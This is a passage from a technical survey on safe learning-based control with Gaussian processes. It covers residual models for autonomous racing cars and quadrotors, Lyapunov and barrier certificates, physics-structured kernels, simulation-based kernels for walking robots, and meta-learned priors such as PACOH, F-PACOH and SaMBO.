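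Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Based MPC for Autonomous Driving Using a Low Dimensional Residual Model*, reduced the five inputs to three. They measured the car's mass, dimensions, inertia and air drag beforehand and attributed the remaining error to the tyres, whose grip varies with the road, temperature and wear. The sideways force on a tyre depends mainly on its slip angle, the angle between the direction in which the tyre points and the direction in which it moves. For the front tyres this is

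slip angle = steering angle − arctan((v_y + l ω) / v_x)

where v_x and v_y are the forward and sideways velocities, ω is the yaw rate and l is the distance from the centre of gravity to the front axle. The velocities, the yaw rate and the steering angle thus affect the tyre forces only through the front and rear slip angles. Motor torque is the third input, because driving and cornering forces interact. The derivation assumes small steering angles and small force errors, so that the team can drop the products of the two.

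The team also excluded combinations of the three inputs that the car should avoid, such as slip angles at which the tyres stop gaining grip. The 100 training points then had to cover only the remaining region. These limits are soft, so the optimiser may exceed them but incurs a penalty.

In *MAP2*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced the learned outputs further, to just one, on a one-tenth-scale car. Their controller calculates the sideways acceleration the car needs, then uses a table computed from a tyre model to look up the steering angle that should produce it. The GP adds a correction to that angle. It has seven inputs, but one of them, the angle between the car's heading and its motion, follows from two others, so the inputs can vary in at most six independent ways.

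*Track-centric Iterative Learning for Global Trajectory Optimization in Autonomous Racing* (2026) still uses the 2017 selection, correcting the three velocity states from five inputs. But which outputs need learning depends on the nominal model, and a cruder model leaves more of them to learn. In *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025), the learned part corrects both position coordinates, heading and speed, because the simple planning model differs from the detailed simulation in all four states.

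With the right inputs, a GP may not be necessary. *Contextual Tuning of Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (2021) uses a linear formula with two parameters per output, and this was enough to predict the errors in sideways velocity and yaw rate accurately.

### Quadrotors in fast flight and near the ground

A change of coordinates can also remove inputs. Torrente, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven MPC for Quadrotors*, used a model with thirteen states and four rotor thrusts that left out the effects of air on the moving drone. This omission causes an error in acceleration with three components. In coordinates fixed to the ground, the error depends on the drone's velocity and orientation. In coordinates fixed to the drone's body, the team could drop the orientation, which left three velocities as inputs. They then predicted the error along each body axis from the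 velocity along that axis alone. This gave three GPs with one input each, and a few evenly spaced data points are enough for each GP.

This small model ran inside a controller that updated more than 100 times per second. *Computationally Efficient Data-Driven MPC for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Choo and Kayacan, 2023) reduced the computation further by computing the corrections along the reference trajectory before the optimiser starts. In simulation, this lowered the tracking error by up to 50%, as much as with the GP inside the optimiser.

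When a drone lands, its own airflow changes the force on it near the ground, and simple models describe this ground effect poorly. In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) simulated landings with a ground effect taken from a neural network that an earlier project had trained on real flights. The state was height and vertical velocity, and a landing was safe if the drone touched down at no more than 1 m/s. The learner predicted all three components of the ground-effect force but used only the vertical one to plan and certify landings.

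Unlike the racing teams, Liu and colleagues set out to explore safely. Each round of their algorithm runs as follows.

1. Take a list of candidate descents, from slow to fast, and find the largest predicted standard deviation of the ground effect along each.
2. Multiply it by a factor β to get a bound on the model error, and convert this into a bound on how far the drone can stray from the planned descent.
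3. Discard every descent whose worst case breaks the speed limit at touchdown.
4. Fly the fastest remaining descent and retrain on the new data.

The predictions come from a neural network trained by robust regression, which guards against the worst relationship still compatible with the data. Where the planned descent leaves the region with data, the prediction returns to a wide starting distribution. The drone landed faster with this method than with any of the GPs the team tried. The team attributes the difference to unsuitable kernels, which they found hard to tune with several outputs. But they set β to 1, which covers only 68% of a normal distribution at a single point, so the experiment does not test a high-probability certificate.

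| | States | Learned inputs | Learned outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewing and colleagues, real miniature car | 6 | 5 | 3 | mean lap from 10.32 to 9.61 s, one-step model error from 0.73 to 0.33 |
| Li and colleagues, real car | 8 | 3 | 3 | lap from 136.4 to 131.4 s, yaw-rate error from 0.019 to 0.009 rad/s |
| Huang and colleagues, real car at one-tenth scale | 3 in the planner | 7 | 1 | mean lap from 6.83 to 6.76 s, mean distance from the planned line from 14.3 to 10.6 cm |
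| Torrente and colleagues, quadrotor | 13 | 1 per axis | 3 | tracking error up to 70% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, simulated landing | 2 | 2 | 3, of which 1 used | faster landing than with GPs |

The row for Huang and colleagues compares their controller with and without the GP at the highest speed on one of two tracks. On the other track, the GP reduced the mean distance by only 7% at the highest speed and increased it from 4.7 to 5.0 cm at the lowest speed. Li and colleagues drove one lap with each controller, so chance may account for some of the five-second difference.

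None of these experiments compares a GP on the selected inputs with a GP on all of them, so they show that small residual models work but not how many measurements the selection saved. The racing experiments also tested performance more than certified safety. On the miniature cars, the safety margin at the edge of the track was one standard deviation of the predicted position. A circle of that radius contains as little as 39% of a two-dimensional normal distribution, and the controller applied the margin only to the first 20 of 30 planned steps. Huang and colleagues raised the speed step by step until the car crashed.

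### An omitted input looks like noise

Suppose air drag slows a drone along its forward axis by 0.02 |v| v_x, where v_x is the forward velocity and |v| the total speed. At v_x = 5 m/s, the drag is 0.5 m/s² in straight flight. If the drone also moves sideways at 12 m/s, its total speed is 13 m/s and the forward drag rises to 1.3 m/s². A GP whose only input is v_x would get both drag values for the same input.

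If half of the data come from each kind of flight, the GP's mean is 0.9 and the scatter looks like noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. After 100 readings, the standard deviation of the GP's estimate falls to 0.04. With β = 2, the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.98 and contains neither of the two true values, and more data would narrow it without making it more accurate.

The learner can add the apparent noise back, which widens the interval to between 0.1 and 1.7 and covers both cases. This works for a single step but not for a plan. Over one second, or 100 steps, independent errors of 0.4 m/s² largely cancel and change the velocity by about 0.04 m/s. The error from the omitted input keeps its sign while the drone flies sideways, so it changes the velocity by 0.4 m/s in the same second. It also violates an assumption of the theorem behind the confidence factor, which requires noise with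 mean zero whatever the learner has chosen to do.

Omitting v_y is more dangerous when all the data come from straight flights. The readings then cluster tightly around 0.5, the noise looks small, and nothing in the data reveals the missing input. On the first diagonal flight, the prediction is off by 0.8 m/s² even though its interval is very narrow. Safe explorers are prone to this error because they begin with gentle manoeuvres and gradually move to more aggressive ones. If v_y were an input, the interval at a sideways speed of 12 m/s would still be wide, and the learner would not yet certify the flight.

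The real designs also leave out inputs that can matter. Li and colleagues treat the drag coefficient as exact. If it is wrong, the error grows with the square of the speed. Speed is not among their three inputs, and the same slip angles and torque can occur at 5 and at 10 m/s. On the miniature cars, the heading would matter if the floor sloped. A two-degree slope would change the acceleration along the car by up to 0.34 m/s², with a sign that depends on which way the car faces.

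Omitting outputs requires a stronger assumption, because the model gives them no uncertainty of their own. Even a small separate error in such an output falls outside its interval. Such errors can occur even when the physics is exact, because a controller computes in discrete time steps. In the noise-free race simulation of 2017, the controller with the true equations still had a mean one-step error of 0.18 for this reason, compared with 1.20 for the uncorrected model. The full GP also learned part of the discretisation error, and its mean error was 0.09.

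### Learning along a certificate

If the aim is only to certify safety, the learner can predict even less. A proof by Liu and colleagues shows why. For a drone of mass m on a vertical path, let e be a weighted sum of its errors in height and velocity, K the controller's gain and ε the error in the predicted force. The function V = m e² then changes at the rate

dV/dt = −2K e² + 2 e ε

The model error enters only through the scalar 2eε. V falls whenever |e| is larger than |ε|/K, so a bound on ε also bounds the tracking error, and a higher gain K tightens that bound.

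The same works for any Lyapunov function V. In many robots the command enters the dynamics linearly, so that

dx/dt = h₀(x) + h₁(x) u + g₀(x) + g₁(x) u

where h₀ and h₁ form the nominal model and g₀ and g₁ the residual. Write ∇V for the list of slopes of V in each state. By the chain rule,

dV/dt = ∇V · (h₀ + h₁ u) + Δ(x, u), with Δ(x, u) = ∇V · g₀ + (∇V · g₁) u

The engineer can compute the first term. The unknown part Δ is a single number no matter how many states the system has, and it is affine in the command (a constant plus a linear term). In *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Taylor and colleagues (2019) learn this projected error instead of the full residual. To get training data, the learner estimates dV/dt from recorded states and subtracts the nominal term.

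With a GP for Δ that has mean μ and standard deviation s, the controller looks for a command u that satisfies

∇V · (h₀ + h₁ u) + μ(x, u) + β s(x, u) ≤ −λ V(x)

where λ > 0 sets how fast V must fall. If the intervals are calibrated, V then falls at least that fast on the true system. For a barrier function b, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, the signs are reversed:

∇b · (h₀ + h₁ u) + μ(x, u) − β s(x, u) ≥ −λ b(x)

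Here μ and s describe the error in db/dt. The condition limits how fast b can fall, and this limit tightens as the system nears the edge, so b never becomes negative.

A suitable kernel makes these conditions easy to solve. Castañeda and colleagues (2021) use one that is affine in the command, of the form

k = k₀(x, x̃) + Σⱼ uⱼ ũⱼ kⱼ(x, x̃)

for two pairs (x, u) and (x̃, ũ). The GP's mean is then affine in u and its variance is quadratic in u. The condition becomes a second-order cone constraint, a convex type that standard solvers handle quickly.

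Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. Suppose one unit of command lowers dV/dt by 2 according to the GP's mean, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With β = 2, the learner can certify a reduction of 1.2. If the standard deviation is 1.2, it can certify none, because a larger command widens the interval faster than it lowers the mean. The learner therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of its commands' effect before it can certify any correction.

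Projecting first can reduce the safety margin, as a comparison with *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) shows. That paper learns the whole dynamics and then bounds a single safety index, which combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach. Its margin is β times the index's steepest slope times the sum of the standard deviations of all outputs. If six outputs each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the index depends on just one of them, with slope 1, this margin is 0.6β, while the projected error needs a margin of only 0.1β.

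Projection reduces the number of outputs, but it can bring back inputs that the physics model had removed. A barrier function b for the edge of a race track depends on the car's position and heading, so ∇b and Δ do too. The errors in the tyre forces depend on neither position nor heading. It can then be better to learn the small residual g(z) and multiply it by ∇b · B_d, which the engineer can compute exactly. The learner has three outputs instead of one, but it needs fewer inputs, and each output still contributes to the margin only as far as it affects b.

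Projection also assumes that a certificate built for the nominal model is valid for the true system. For example, suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 10 m/s, with brakes that should slow it at 8 m/s². A natural barrier function b is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which is v²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m. At 8 m from the wall, b is 1.75 m and the state counts as safe. But if the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop and cannot avoid hitting the wall. With λ = 1 per second, the condition lets b fall at no more than 1.75 m/s, but b falls at 5 m/s even under full braking. Even a learner that knew Δ perfectly would find that no command meets the condition, because the car had to start braking 4.5 m earlier.

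Zhao and colleagues avoid this by fitting the certificate to the learned model. They collect data, then set the weight on approach speed in the index so that some allowed command always keeps the index within its limit. This requires that the commands can always slow the approach by some minimum amount. It also requires a data point for every cell of a grid over the full state space, so the number of samples again grows exponentially with the number of states.

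## Building physics and simulation into the kernel

A nominal model changes the GP's mean but does not reduce the information gain γ. Building physics into the kernel can save more trials because it restricts the set of candidate functions.

### Known equations with unknown coefficients

The pendulum's angular acceleration was (9.81/l) sin θ − ηω/(ml²) + u/(ml²). An engineer who trusts this equation but does not know the length, mass or friction can write it as

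f(z) = w₁ sin θ + w₂ ω + w₃ u = φ(z)ᵀ w

where φ(z) lists the three known features and w the three unknown weights. If the prior for w is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, then f is a GP with the kernel

k(z, z′) = φ(z)ᵀ Σ φ(z′)

The usual formulas for the GP's mean and standard deviation still apply, but the kernel's function space now has only three dimensions. Without noise, three measurements at suitable states determine the weights, and therefore the acceleration at every other state. The squared norm of f is wᵀ Σ⁻¹ w, so the norm bound B, which is otherwise hard to choose, can be computed from plausible ranges for mass, length and friction.

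With p weights, the information gain after T measurements is at most

γ ≤ (p/2) ln(1 + T κ² / (p σ²))

where κ is the largest prior standard deviation of f at any permitted input. With the drone's values of κ = 0.25 and σ = 0.1, a thousand measurements give at most 11.5 for the pendulum, whereas the ceiling for an arbitrary function was about 990. The number of inputs does not appear in the bound. The torques of a rigid six-joint robot arm depend on 18 inputs (an angle, a velocity and an acceleration per joint), but they are linear in ten constants per link, which describe its mass, centre of mass and inertia. Two friction coefficients per joint bring the total to 72 weights, and the bound after a thousand torque readings is about 160.

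This kernel assigns no uncertainty to effects missing from the equation. Suppose friction slows the pendulum by 0.1 ω², but the equation assumes that friction is proportional to ω. After 100 readings at 1 rad/s with a noise level of 0.1 rad/s², the learner estimates a friction coefficient of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. At 5 rad/s, it predicts a deceleration of 0.5 ± 0.1 rad/s² with β = 2, but the true value is 2.5. A Matérn kernel with a lengthscale of 1 rad/s would still give a wide interval there. Scampicchio and colleagues point out that choosing the features is difficult without much knowledge of the function.

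The usual remedy is to add a flexible kernel for the remainder, as the two pendulum teams did with their Matérn kernel. The information gain of the summed kernel is at most the sum of the two kernels' gains. A flexible kernel with a small standard deviation adds little at first, but its contribution grows with the same exponents as before.

### Laws that hold whatever the coefficients

Some knowledge does not depend on the values of the coefficients. If the pendulum's angle, velocity and torque all change sign, so does its acceleration, whatever its mass or length. For a kernel k that depends only on distance, the new kernel

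½ [k(z, z′) − k(z, −z′)]

allows only functions with this symmetry, so a measurement on the left also counts as one on the right. That halves the region to explore without changing the exponents. A continuous symmetry saves more because it removes an input, as when the racing teams left out the car's position. If the motor is in fact stronger in one direction, the learner will be confident and wrong about the side it has not tried.

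Energy conservation is a stronger restriction. In Hamiltonian mechanics, a single function H(q, p), the energy, determines how the positions q and momenta p change:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The derivatives of a GP are jointly normal, and their covariances are second derivatives of its kernel. A learner can therefore put a GP on H and fit it to measured rates of change. For a system with n joints, one function replaces 2n separate outputs, and each measurement informs all of them, though the function still has 2n inputs. Every H drawn from this GP stays constant along the motion it generates, because the two products in dH/dt cancel.

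Real machines have friction and motors. A port-Hamiltonian model adds them:

dz/dt = (S − R) ∇H + G u

Here z contains positions and momenta, S is antisymmetric and produces the energy-conserving part, R is positive semidefinite and describes friction, and G describes how the command u enters the dynamics. The energy can then rise no faster than the power the command supplies. If the engineer knows S, R and G, a GP on H again gives a GP on the dynamics.

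The Lagrangian form uses velocities v instead of momenta. For an arm it gives

torque = M(q) a + c(q, v) + ∇V(q) + friction

where a is the acceleration, M the mass matrix, V the potential energy, and c a term that follows from M. This form does reduce the input dimension. Without friction, the torques of a six-joint arm depend on 18 inputs, but M and V depend only on the six angles. The price is 22 functions to learn, 21 distinct entries of M and one potential. The torque is linear in all of them, so GPs on M and V give a GP on the torque. But a normal distribution also gives some probability to negative masses.

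Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, avoid negative masses by using neural networks instead of GPs. They construct M, and a friction matrix D that multiplies the velocity, so that both are positive definite. The learned energy then changes at the rate vᵀτ − vᵀDv, where τ is the applied torque, so it always falls when the machine moves without power. They tested the model on a real double pendulum, using only five 11.7-second recordings for training, and on an industrial robot with six joints. The model predicted better than earlier Lagrangian networks and about as well as an unstructured network. The structure helped most in states outside the training data and when data were scarce. The model cannot represent friction with memory, such as a joint that sticks before it moves. It also gives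 no confidence intervals, which a certificate would need.

### Which of the assumptions helps

A Hamiltonian model makes several assumptions at once. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested these assumptions separately on simulated pendulums with rigid rods or springs as links. They compared networks that learn the Hamiltonian H with unconstrained networks that learn the rates of change, using forecasts 20 times as long as the training sequences.

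Energy conservation did not explain the advantage of the Hamiltonian networks. For a given forecast error, Hamiltonian and unconstrained networks violated conservation of the true energy equally, and the violation grew roughly in proportion to time in both. A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy it has learned, which can differ from the real one. Hamiltonian motion is also symplectic, meaning it preserves areas in the space of positions and momenta. Adding a penalty that pushed the unconstrained network toward this property gave negligible benefit, even at the best penalty strength.

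Most of the Hamiltonian network's gain came from a much simpler assumption, that position changes only through velocity. Building dq/dt = v into the unconstrained network made it nearly match the Hamiltonian one. A gap remained for systems described by angles, because the formula for the Hamiltonian H is much shorter than the one for the accelerations. In MuJoCo, a simulator of robots with motors and contacts, the Hamiltonian networks did worse than unconstrained ones on every system tested, and the network with only dq/dt = v did much better than both.

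The racing teams had already used this assumption when they excluded position from the learned outputs. It is safe to impose because it also holds under friction and contact.

Later work partly supports these findings. In *Frequency-Structured Hamiltonian Neural Network for Multi-Timescale Dynamics* (2026), the energy error of Hamiltonian and symplectic networks also grew over time on one of four test systems, FPUT, a chain of masses joined by nonlinear springs. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026), however, derives a limit on the energy error that does not grow with time. The two results are compatible because the error can grow until it reaches the limit. If the learned H has slopes within δ of the true ones throughout a convex region of width D, its energy error cannot exceed δD while the motion stays in that region, but δ may be large away from the data.

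The most detailed recent test suggests that structure matters more over very long forecasts. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, removed one component at a time from models of three simulated systems and ran them for at least 100 times the training length. Conserving a learned energy was not enough to keep the forecasts bounded. In a simulation of charged particles in a field, the team also had to restrict the energy to functions that confine the motion, and to derive the force on the particles and their effect on the field from the same energy. Correct predictions for a new value of gravity depended instead on using the fact that the equations are linear in gravity. A shallow-water model trained at a gravity of 1.0 predicted motion at 1.5 with an error of about 10⁻¹⁰ when it used this fact and about 1 when it did not.

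Here too, the wrong structure did harm. A quadratic energy fitted to a system with a strong enough quartic term performed worse than an unstructured network of the same size. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) also found that building in a split between kinetic and potential energy helps when the split is correct. But a model without that split, given weak guidance from known energy values, learned a quantity that matched the true energy with an R² of at least 0.996.

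How a model represents the energy also matters, which fits Gruver and colleagues' result for angles. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (2026) splits the energy into interactions between neighbouring parts and reuses the same law for each. This gave more accurate long forecasts than other structure-preserving models. The split is attractive for safe exploration because each law has only a few inputs. In a chain of 20 identical springs, for example, the learner needs one function of a single spring's extension rather than a function of all 20 extensions.

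### Using a simulator to measure similarity

Tuning a controller raises a different problem, because no short equation links its parameters to the robot's performance. A simulator can compute that link, even if inaccurately. The learner simulates controller x, summarises its behaviour as a short list of numbers s(x), and uses the kernel

k(x, x′) = k₀(s(x), s(x′))

where k₀ is an ordinary kernel. Two controllers count as similar if they behave alike in simulation, however different their parameters are. The GP then works with as many inputs as s has entries.

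Antonova, Rai and Atkeson (2016), in *Sample Efficient Optimization for Learning Controllers for Bipedal Locomotion*, applied this to a simulated two-legged walker with 16 controller parameters. They simulated 100,000 parameter settings for five seconds each and gave points at every step for things such as bending the knee and leaning the torso forward. The kernel's only input was the total score. They then changed the masses by up to 15%, made the ground uneven and searched for a controller that could walk for 100 seconds. The search found one in 25 to 30 trials, while the same search with an ordinary kernel on the 16 parameters found none in 100.

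Rai, Antonova and colleagues (2018) moved to a real robot, the 64 kg ATRIAS, in *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots*. They used a similar gait score. As an alternative, they trained a neural network to predict a summary of the simulated motion, such as walking time and final position.

| Robot | Parameters | Features | Runs that found a walking controller | With an ordinary kernel |
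|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATRIAS | 5 | 1 | 5 of 5 within 3 trials | 3 of 5 within 10, 4 of 5 within 20 |
| ATRIAS | 9 | 1 | 3 of 3 within 5 trials | 0 of 3 within 10 |
| ATRIAS | 9 | 4 | 5 of 5 within 6 trials | 2 of 5 within 10 |
| simulated walker | 16 | 8 | over 90% after 25 trials | 90% after 90 trials |

The hardware experiments have few runs, and the baseline varies. On the 16-parameter walker, the ordinary kernel needed about 90 trials in 2018 but failed within 100 in 2016, so it is uncertain how much the simulation-based kernels reduce the number of trials. They did consistently reduce it, however, even though the simulator was far from perfect. Of randomly chosen five-parameter controllers, 27.5% walked in simulation but only 10% walked on the robot.

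Rai and colleagues also deliberately degraded the simulator. They used a detailed simulation in place of the robot and computed the features with cruder simulations, one with simplified gears and another that also left out the boom that holds the robot. The controller had 50 parameters, and they ran each method 50 times with 50 trials per run.

| Use of the simulator | Simplified gears | Simplified gears, no boom |
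|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary kernel) | 70% of runs walked | 70% |
| gait score in the kernel | 100% | about 90% |
| 13 learned features in the kernel | 100% | 100% |
| gait score plus mismatch correction | 100% | 100%, after 35 trials |
| simulated cost as the prior mean | clearly better than no simulator | slightly worse than no simulator |

The mismatch correction compares each tested controller's simulated score with its real score. A second GP predicts this difference for untested controllers, and the prediction becomes an extra input to the kernel.

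With the crudest simulator, putting the simulator's information in the kernel was safer than putting it in the prior mean. A wrong mean directs the search toward controllers that fail on the robot, whereas a kernel only groups the controllers, and trials on the robot show which groups are good.

A simulator can also be a single formula. Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2017), in *On the Design of LQR Kernels for Efficient Controller Learning*, considered a system x′ = ax + bu + noise with the controller u = Fx. Linear-quadratic control, the standard theory for linear systems with a quadratic cost, gives the long-run cost of the gain F. With unit weights and unit noise it is

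s(F) = (1 + F²) / (1 − (a + bF)²)

The first kernel, a constant times s(F) s(F′), fixes the shape of the cost curve and leaves only its height to learn. With exact values of a and b, four trials gave an almost perfect fit, but when both were about 10% off, the fit was visibly worse. The second kernel averages this product over all a and b in a given range and fitted both systems well.

There was only one gain to tune, so these kernels did not reduce the number of dimensions to search. On a simulated nonlinear system, they brought the average error in the estimated best cost to between 0.30 and 0.35 after two trials. With a standard kernel, the error was 1.34 after two trials and reached 0.35 after four. Refitting a and b during learning was unreliable at first and produced outliers in about 75% of simulations with two data points. The team also used the assumed range of a and b to exclude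 gains that might make the system unstable. If the real system were outside that range, both the kernel and the set of gains treated as safe could be wrong.

### Two controllers that look the same in simulation

The walking experiments had no safety constraint, so a wrong grouping led only to extra trials and falls. In certified exploration, it can produce a false certificate. Suppose the simulator gives controllers x and x′ the same features. Then k(x, x′) = k(x, x), and the GP's mean and standard deviation are identical for both, so a safe trial of x certifies x′ even if x′ is unsafe.

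Suppose a safety margin must stay above zero, with the drone's prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The true margin is 0.3 for x and −0.1 for x′, so x′ is unsafe. One trial of x with a measurement of 0.3 gives a posterior mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.09. With β = 2, the lower end of the interval for x′ is 0.07, so the learner may try x′ next. More trials of x raise this lower end further above the true margin, and after ten trials it is 0.23.

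A larger norm bound B does not help, because every function in this kernel's function space has the form h(s(x)) and so takes the same value at x and x′. The true margin differs between the two points, so it has no finite norm in that space. A wrong prior mean is less dangerous in this respect, because with an ordinary kernel the GP's standard deviation at x′ stays near 0.25 until the learner has tested a point close to x′.

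Such coincidences are likely when one number summarises a whole gait. In the 2016 score, ten steps that each earn two points count the same as five steps that each earn four. Rai and colleagues noticed that controllers that take many quick steps and then fall could get misleadingly high scores, so they multiplied the score by the fraction of the simulation that the robot survived. But their simulations for the kernel lasted only 3.5 to 5 seconds, and for the 50-parameter controller even the simulator's own results differed between 5-second and 30-second runs. A controller that falls after 20 seconds can therefore get the same score as one that keeps walking. This makes groups of high-scoring controllers dangerous. Antonova and colleagues point out that clearly unstable controllers also form a group, with scores near zero, but that group is harmless because a fall by one controller counts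 against all the others.

The mismatch correction cannot prevent the first accident. It initially predicts zero mismatch everywhere, and if x behaves on the robot as it did in simulation, the prediction for x′ stays at zero. The GP therefore treats x and x′ as identical until the robot has tried x′ and fallen.

More features make coincidences rarer, but each one adds an input and so requires more trials. Another option is to add an ordinary kernel on the original parameters, as Marco and colleagues do for the part of the cost function that their linear model misses. Suppose this second kernel has a standard deviation of 0.15 and x and x′ are far apart in their parameters. Even after unlimited trials of x, the interval for x′ runs from −0.17 to 0.62, which contains the true margin of −0.1, and the learner does not certify x′. But the engineer has to choose the standard deviation without knowing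 how wrong the simulator is, and the added kernel has as many inputs as the controller has parameters.

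## Gaussian process priors learned from related tasks

Meta-learning uses data from many related tasks to learn a prior for a new one. Each task can be a machine or one operating condition of a machine, so a factory that installs many machines of the same type can use records from the earlier ones when it sets up the next. This requires neither equations nor a simulator. Meta-learning can also supply the kernel, which engineers otherwise choose by judgement. The film test of Sui and colleagues, which took its prior from other users' ratings, was a simple case.

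### Averages and covariances across tasks

Suppose there is a finite list of settings and the engineer has measured all of them on each of N earlier machines. The prior mean at a setting is then the average of its N readings, and the kernel is the sample covariance across machines:

k̂(a, a′) = Σᵢ (yᵢ(a) − μ̂(a)) (yᵢ(a′) − μ̂(a′)) / (N − 1)

Here yᵢ(a) is the reading of machine i at setting a, and μ̂(a) is the average. This kernel has no lengthscale, so two distant settings count as closely related if the machines that did well at one also did well at the other. If the machines differ in only a few ways, the information gain γ grows as slowly as it does for a known equation with a few unknown coefficients.

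Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018), in *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, analysed this estimator. (Bayesian optimization is the search for the best setting with a probabilistic model such as a GP.) They proved that, as the numbers of tasks and trials grow, the best setting tried comes within a constant of the true optimum, and that this constant is proportional to the measurement noise. There was no safety constraint. The theorem makes three demands on the offline data:

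- The functions of all the old tasks and of the new one must be independent draws from the same GP.
- For T trials on the new task, there must be at least T + 2 + 4 ln(6/δ) old tasks. With 30 trials and δ = 5%, that means 52.
- Each old task needs a reading at every setting, or at least enough readings for matrix completion, a method that fills gaps in a table whose rows follow a few common patterns.

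The number of tasks has to exceed the number of trials because N machines can differ from their average in at most N − 1 independent ways. After N − 1 trials on a new machine, the estimated kernel would leave no uncertainty at any setting, however unusual the machine was. To compensate, Wang, Kim and Kaelbling multiply the estimated variance after t trials by (N − 1)/(N − t − 1) and use a larger confidence factor when tasks are few. For round 30 and δ = 5%, their formula gives a confidence factor of about 25 with 52 tasks, 4.7 with 200 and 3.5 with 1,000.

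The requirement for complete tables is hard to meet in safe exploration. Matrix completion usually assumes that gaps occur at random, but careful operators will have avoided the same dangerous settings on every machine. The table then has no readings for the settings the next learner most needs to know about.

### Why a good fit is overconfident

For continuous settings, researchers replace the table with neural networks. *Meta-Learning Mean Functions for Gaussian Processes* (2019) reports that learning the mean and the kernel together consistently gave the best results. The method in *PACOH* (2020) does this with one network for the mean m_θ and another, Φ, that turns each input into a list of features. The kernel then compares the features:

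k_θ(x, x′) = ½ exp(−‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖²)

Training can therefore stretch the input space where the function changes quickly and compress it where the function is flat. Both networks have four layers of 32 neurons. With two inputs, the mean network alone has about 3,300 adjustable weights.

The usual way to fit such a prior is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the prior gives to the readings of each task. For a task with T readings y at inputs X, its logarithm is

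ln p(y | X, θ) = −½ rᵀ (K_θ + σ²I)⁻¹ r − ½ ln det(K_θ + σ²I) − (T/2) ln 2π, with r = y − m_θ(X)

The first term penalises readings far from the prior mean relative to the prior's width, and the second penalises a wide prior. Together they favour the narrowest prior that still covers the tasks seen so far. When there have been few tasks, that prior is too narrow for the next task.

The effect is large even at a single setting. Suppose a safety margin varies between machines according to a normal distribution, and the engineer can measure it without noise. A maximum-likelihood fit sets the prior mean to the average of the observed margins and the prior variance to their mean squared deviation from that average. An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean should contain the next machine's margin about 95% of the time. With one earlier machine, the interval has zero width.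 It actually contains the next margin 55% of the time with two earlier machines, 71% with three, 82% with five and 93% with twenty.

A kernel with a single lengthscale and variance is less prone to this error because it pools the data from all settings. A flexible network can fit a separate mean and width in each part of the input space, so it can make the error everywhere.

*PACOH* counters overfitting with a normal distribution over the network weights that favours small weights. But it is hard to tell from the size of the weights how wide the uncertainty intervals are where there is no data. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) reports that such methods kept the mean predictions from overfitting but not the uncertainty estimates.

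### Pulling the prior back to an ordinary GP

F-PACOH, a successor of PACOH, compares functions instead of weights. With n tasks, it minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [−(1/Tᵢ) ln p(yᵢ | Xᵢ, θ)] + λ · E[D(X)]

The first part is the marginal likelihood again, with a minus sign because the method minimises. Dividing by Tᵢ, the number of readings in task i, keeps tasks with many readings from dominating the sum. The second part measures how far the learned prior is from an ordinary GP with mean zero and a squared-exponential kernel. The method draws m inputs X at random from the whole domain and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two priors' distributions of the values there:

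D(X) = ½ [tr(K⁻¹K_θ) + m_θᵀ K⁻¹ m_θ − m + ln(det K / det K_θ)]

K and K_θ are the matrices of kernel values at X under the ordinary and learned priors, and m_θ is the vector of learned means at X. The trace grows as the learned prior becomes wider relative to the ordinary one, and the next term grows as the learned mean moves away from zero. The logarithm grows without limit as the learned prior narrows. With a single input and a learned mean of zero, the penalty is 0.32 when the learned standard deviation is half the ordinary one, 1.8 when it is a tenth and 4.1 when it is a hundredth.

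Where there are no readings, only this penalty applies, so the learned prior stays close to the ordinary GP. The likelihood can outweigh the penalty where there are many readings. The weight λ falls as the number of tasks grows.

F-PACOH therefore still requires the user to choose a kernel. In regions without data, its intervals are only as good as the lengthscale and variance the user supplies for the ordinary GP.

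### SaMBO: choosing the fallback kernel from data

Rothfuss and colleagues use the offline data to choose these two numbers as well. Their method, SaMBO, runs four steps separately for the performance function and the safety constraint.

1. Test candidate kernels for calibration. For a given lengthscale and variance, the learner fits an ordinary GP to the first readings of an old task and checks how many of the later readings fall inside its intervals. It repeats this for different splits, confidence levels and tasks. The kernel passes only if the intervals contain at least the stated share of readings each time.
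2. Among the kernels that pass, find the sharpest, meaning the one with the smallest average standard deviation on the held-out readings.
3. Run F-PACOH with this kernel in the ordinary GP.
4. Start a safe optimiser on the new task with the learned priors. The optimiser is either SafeOpt or GoOSE, a related algorithm that enlarges the safe set only in directions that look useful for the final result.

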